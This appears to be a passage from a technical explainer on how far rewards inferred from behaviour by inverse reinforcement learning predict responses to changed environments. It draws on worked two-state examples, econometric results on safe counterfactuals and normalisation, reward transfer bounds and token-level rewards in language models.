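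If the problem ends early, the reward at the new last step still subtracts the expected potential of the next state, but there is no next step at which the agent would get that potential back.

The table gives the predicted probability that the agent chooses "move" in A at step 0. In the fourth row, the effects of the two actions are swapped, so "stay" takes the agent from A to B or from B to A, and "move" leaves it where it is.

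| Change | Likes the trip | Likes B | Paid to enter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Temperature halved | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Charge of 1 for being in B at step 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Effects of stay and move swapped at step 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.99999 |
| Problem ends after one step | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.998 |

After the swap, an agent that likes B chooses "stay" to get there, while an agent that enjoys moving for its own sake keeps moving. The agent that was rewarded for entering B now gets 4.777 for moving and also avoids B, so it almost never stays. The remainder accounts for these differences exactly. The potential that turns "Likes the trip" into "Likes B" is 1.386 at B in step 1, so the swap subtracts 1.386 from moving and adds 1.386 to staying. The log odds of moving fall by 2.773, from 1.386 to −1.386.

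These predictions assume that the agent is rewarded for the action it takes. If it is instead rewarded for the state it reaches, the swap only exchanges the names of the two actions, and all three rewards predict 0.2. This is why the 1999 shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell holds in every environment, because its shaping term uses the state that actually comes next, not an average under the old transition law. We can't tell from behaviour in the old environment whether the agent is rewarded for the action or for the state it reaches.

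Choosing the wrong fitting reward doesn't matter in a longer problem if we know the rewards at the extra steps, since they only replace one known terminal reward with another. Usually we would have to extrapolate those rewards from the earlier steps. If we add a third step and assume that it has the same rewards as step 1, the three fitting rewards give probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.007 that the agent will head for B at step 1.

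Choosing the wrong fitting reward matters less when the change in circumstances is small. Suppose two explanations of the couriers' behaviour differ by €50 in the value of a sound van in week 11, and λ is €40. Both predict that couriers with a worn van book a service half the time in week 10, when a service works with probability 0.8. If the garage improves to 0.9, the two explanations differ by €5 in the advantage of booking, and one still predicts 50% while the other predicts 53%. If the garage deteriorates to 0.2, the difference is €30 and the predictions are 50% and 32%.

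### Which policy predictions survive

Predictions like the one about the Danish car tax depend on which changes are safe. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that decision rules change when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to behaviour under one policy may not hold after that policy changes.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which predictions are the same for every reward that fits. Their setting has an infinite horizon and an unchanging reward. They pick a reference action J and treat its rewards as the free numbers. If we add k(s) to the reward for J, we must add A_a k to the reward for each other action a to keep the behaviour the same, where

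A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)^{-1}.

When only the transition law or only the discount factor changes, all fitting rewards predict the same new behaviour if and only if the change leaves the matrices A_a the same, which few changes do.

Changes to payoffs divide as follows:

- Adding a known amount to any reward is safe, as is multiplying every reward by one common number.
- Removing an action is safe if the transitions for the other actions stay the same.
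- Cutting some payoffs by a percentage is generally unsafe.
- Giving one group of agents another group's payoffs is unsafe if it covers only some actions. If it covers all of them, it is safe when the two groups face the same transitions.
- Adding a new action is safe only if its payoff and its transitions are suitable combinations of those of existing actions.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider changes that make the new payoffs a linear function of the old ones plus known amounts. They prove that the first item is essentially the only such change that is safe for every transition law. The one exception is adding the same number to all payoffs, which changes nothing. For finite horizons, they credit Aguirregabiria with the result on known amounts in problems with two actions, and Arcidiacono and Miller with extending it to more actions and to environments that change over time.

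A fitted reward can mispredict the effect of a percentage change in payoffs, because that effect depends on the payoffs' levels, which choices don't reveal. If we halve all the rewards at step 0 in the two-state example, the predicted probability that the agent heads for B becomes 0.67 under "Likes the trip" and 0.14 under "Paid to enter B", but stays at 0.80 under "Likes B".

A reward can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about who gains. If we double every reward in the example and keep λ = 1, "Likes the trip" and "Likes B" both predict odds of 16 to 1 for B. But the first implies that the agent's total value falls by 1.08, and the second implies that it rises by 0.53. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that known additive payments also avoid this problem, because every fitting reward gives the same change in value.

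### When setting a reward to zero does harm

The convention of setting one action's reward to zero does not affect the safe predictions above, but it can change the others, as Hao and colleagues warn.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show this with a simulated firm that enters and leaves a market. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 in each period it stays active, and it receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. A researcher who knows the firm's operating profits and its behaviour must still assume a value for one of these three numbers. The table compares the truth with two common choices. The probabilities and values are for a market in its middle state, where an inactive firm originally enters with probability 87.5% and an active one stays with probability 80.9%.

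| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Enters, after a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Enters, after a 10% cut in entry cost | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Stays active, after a 10% cut in entry cost | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Gain in value to an inactive firm from the 10% cut | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |

In the true model the two subsidies are the same, because 0.9 is 10% of the entry cost of 9. If the researcher assumes that leaving earns nothing, they need another reason for firms to enter, and infer that firms receive 0.5 for entering. A 10% cut then reduces that payment, so it acts as a tax. If the researcher instead assumes that being active costs nothing, they need a very large scrap value to explain why firms leave and a very large entry cost to explain why they don't all come back. A 10% cut in that entry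 cost is more than the entire true entry cost.

The same thing happens with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated how American landowners choose between crops and other uses, first assuming that some switching costs were zero and then using land prices instead of that assumption. They treated a field's resale price as a measurement of its value function, which choices alone don't determine. The land prices led them to reject the zero-cost assumption. Both versions gave a long-run elasticity of 0.57 for the response of cropland to crop returns, but their predictions differed for a higher cost of replanting crops, which was meant to resemble a fertiliser tax and defined as a fraction of the inferred benefit of leaving land fallow. Cropland rose by 32% under the zero-cost assumption and fell by 16% when land prices were used.

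Gao (2026) generalises this in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, arguing that data can determine a prediction only if all equivalent versions of the model give the same one. Otherwise, a precise answer comes from the normalisation. Percentage changes in welfare are especially misleading because they depend on where zero is. Gao compares them to saying that the temperature rose by 1,000% when it went from 1°C to 11°C, which is a rise of 3.6% in kelvin.

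Some changes in the transition law are harmless if we know more about the reward. Suppose we know the operating profits, and the unknown costs depend on whether the firm is active but not on the state of the market. Any two rewards that fit then differ by a potential that does not depend on the market. If demand becomes more volatile but the firm's choices have the same effect on whether it is active, the remainder is zero. In the simulation, both researchers correctly predicted the response to such a change.

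### When other people respond

Choosing the wrong fitting reward can matter even for a known payment when several agents affect one another. *Dynamic games* are models in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, explains that a subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behaviour, which is part of its rival's environment. For the rival, the subsidy is therefore like a change in the transition law.

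Road traffic has both kinds of problem. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward which reproduces today's routes need not predict the effects of a toll or a road closure. For a single soft-optimal driver on an otherwise unchanged network, any fitting reward would predict both effects correctly, because a toll is a known payment, provided we know λ in euros, and a closure removes an action. But a toll that diverts thousands of drivers also changes travel times for everyone else. Tran and colleagues found that there is still limited evidence from actual interventions and on whether learned rewards carry over from one network to another.

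### Moving a reward to a new environment

Engineers often want to infer a reward in one environment and use it to train a machine in another. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study how much the machine can lose over an infinite horizon, measured by the true reward, when it optimises the recovered one. Building on their earlier work, they note that unless we restrict the reward's form in advance, we must know it up to a constant for the loss to be zero across any range of transition laws, however narrow.

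Two experts in different environments can provide that knowledge if their equations pass a rank test, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing is not enough when the data contain errors. Their example has two states, and the true reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In the first expert's environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β. The equations pass the rank test for any β above zero. But the experts barely affect the next state, so a reward of −1 for the good state explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly.

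In a different environment, the bad state always leads to the good one, and an agent in the good state can stay or leave. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the paper's example, an agent with the true reward leaves the good state with probability 0.34, while an agent with the recovered reward leaves with probability 0.64.

Their remedy is to measure how different the experts' environments are. Each environment has its own set of changes to the reward that behaviour can't reveal, which forms a flat subspace. Two such subspaces always share the constants. The angle θ between them in the next closest direction shows how well the second expert rules out what the first leaves open. If each expert falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

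ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ/2) ),

where η and σ depend on the problem and on the bonus for randomness. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. The constants can also be huge. With the entropy bonus, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a temperature of 1, the bound includes a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far it can be tightened.

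With one expert, the bound is the larger of two terms. More demonstrations shrink the first. The second grows with the largest angle between the old and new environments, and more data does not reduce it. This fits the van example, where the disagreement was small for a slightly better garage and large for a much worse one.

They tested the theory on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. They then tested the recovered reward with a south wind, and with no wind but the actions relabelled in a cycle. Stronger winds made the experts' environments differ more, and the reward transferred better. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures transfer by the worst loss over a set of environments, for soft-optimal agents with a finite horizon.

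### Assuming a horizon that is too short

So far the observer has known the horizon and discount factor when inferring the reward. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that assuming incorrect values often helps. They gave two IRL algorithms demonstrations by an expert with a discount factor of 0.99, on four kinds of grid task, and varied the discount factor or horizon that the algorithms assumed. They then counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. For every task and every amount of data, the assumed value that gave the fewest such states was below the true one.

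They explain this as a trade-off. A shorter horizon leaves out some of the expert's reasons, but a longer one lets the algorithm fit noise in a small sample. Their bound on the loss has a term for each effect. The first vanishes as the assumed discount factor γ̂ approaches the true one. The second contains 1/(1 − γ̂)² and shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. They suggest choosing γ̂ by cross-validation, holding back a fifth of the demonstrations and keeping the value that best predicts them.

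The explanation works only if the reward is restricted in some way. If the reward can be any function of state and action, every policy is optimal for some reward at every discount factor, so a shorter horizon doesn't rule out any policy. One of their algorithms did restrict the reward to a weighted sum of state features.

Xu and colleagues scored the learned policy against the expert in the same environment, where a wrong horizon can be harmless because the learned reward can make up for it. Their results therefore do not show that a short horizon recovers a reward that works better in other environments. In the two-state example, an observer who assumes γ = 0 will attribute the whole preference of 1.386 to the trip. The resulting reward predicts the original behaviour perfectly, but its predictions are wrong after the swap if the agent really likes B.

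An inferred reward should also be used only with the discount factor assumed when inferring it. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 can explain the same choices by doubling the advantage of being in B. Combining that reward with the true γ = 1 raises the predicted probability of heading for B from 0.8 to 0.94. An observer who only wants to imitate the agent can therefore choose whichever horizon predicts best, but one who wants to predict how the agent will respond to change needs separate evidence about how far ahead it looks.

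### Token-level rewards in language models

Writing an answer is a finite-horizon problem for a language model. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the problem ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The transitions are deterministic because each token is added to the text. The model gives every token positive probability, so the theorem applies, and for any function v of the text so far, some reward makes the model soft-optimal. As with the courier who rolls dice, the existence of such a reward is not evidence that the model is pursuing anything.

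As in any deterministic environment, the probabilities determine the total reward of each complete answer, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. If there is no terminal reward, the total is that constant plus λ times the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. We can therefore compare two answers to the same prompt. We can also compare two possible next tokens if we count each token's reward together with the value of what may follow it.

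Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and λ = 1. Up to the constant, its total reward is −3.00. One consistent reward assigns each token its log-probability, −0.69 for the first and −2.30 for the second. Another gives 0 until the end and then −3.00. A third assigns 5 to the first token and −8.00 to the second. Every language model has a consistent reward that is given only at the end, because the final text contains the whole history of choices.

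Developers often train a model to maximise a reward minus λ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. The theorem then holds with λ log(π/π_ref) in place of λ log π. Treating this log ratio as the reward for each token means setting the value function v to zero. That is fine for ranking complete answers to one prompt, but it doesn't show which word made an answer good or bad.

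The choice of reward matters if the problem changes. Suppose someone lowers the length limit to one token and retrains the model with λ = 1 and no reference model. Under the log-probability reward, the model's first-token probabilities would stay the same. Under the reward given only for finished answers, all opening words would be equally likely.

The choice of reward also matters when the model can call a tool, such as a search engine, whose reply it can't predict. The total reward then includes an extra term for how much better or worse the reply was than expected. That term depends on v, so log-probabilities no longer determine even the total. If a developer replaces the search engine, the transition law changes, and two token-level rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour.

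For text without tools, using IRL instead of ordinary imitation doesn't remove the ambiguity. In their 2026 paper on finite horizons, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the environment is deterministic, as it is here, min-max IRL is equivalent to maximum likelihood for any class of rewards, even on a finite sample. Any preference for one token-level reward over another must therefore come from the class of rewards the developer allows.

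All consistent rewards still agree about the effect of changing λ, but the policy they predict differs from the one users get by lowering a model's sampling temperature. Suppose a model starts its answer with X 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with Y 40% of the time, followed by a single, almost certain ending. Halving λ squares the probability of each complete answer before rescaling. The ten answers that start with X then have a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, against 0.4² = 0.16 for Y, so the new policy starts with X 18% of the time. Halving the sampling temperature instead squares the first token's probabilities without taking the endings into account, so the model starts with X 69% of the time.
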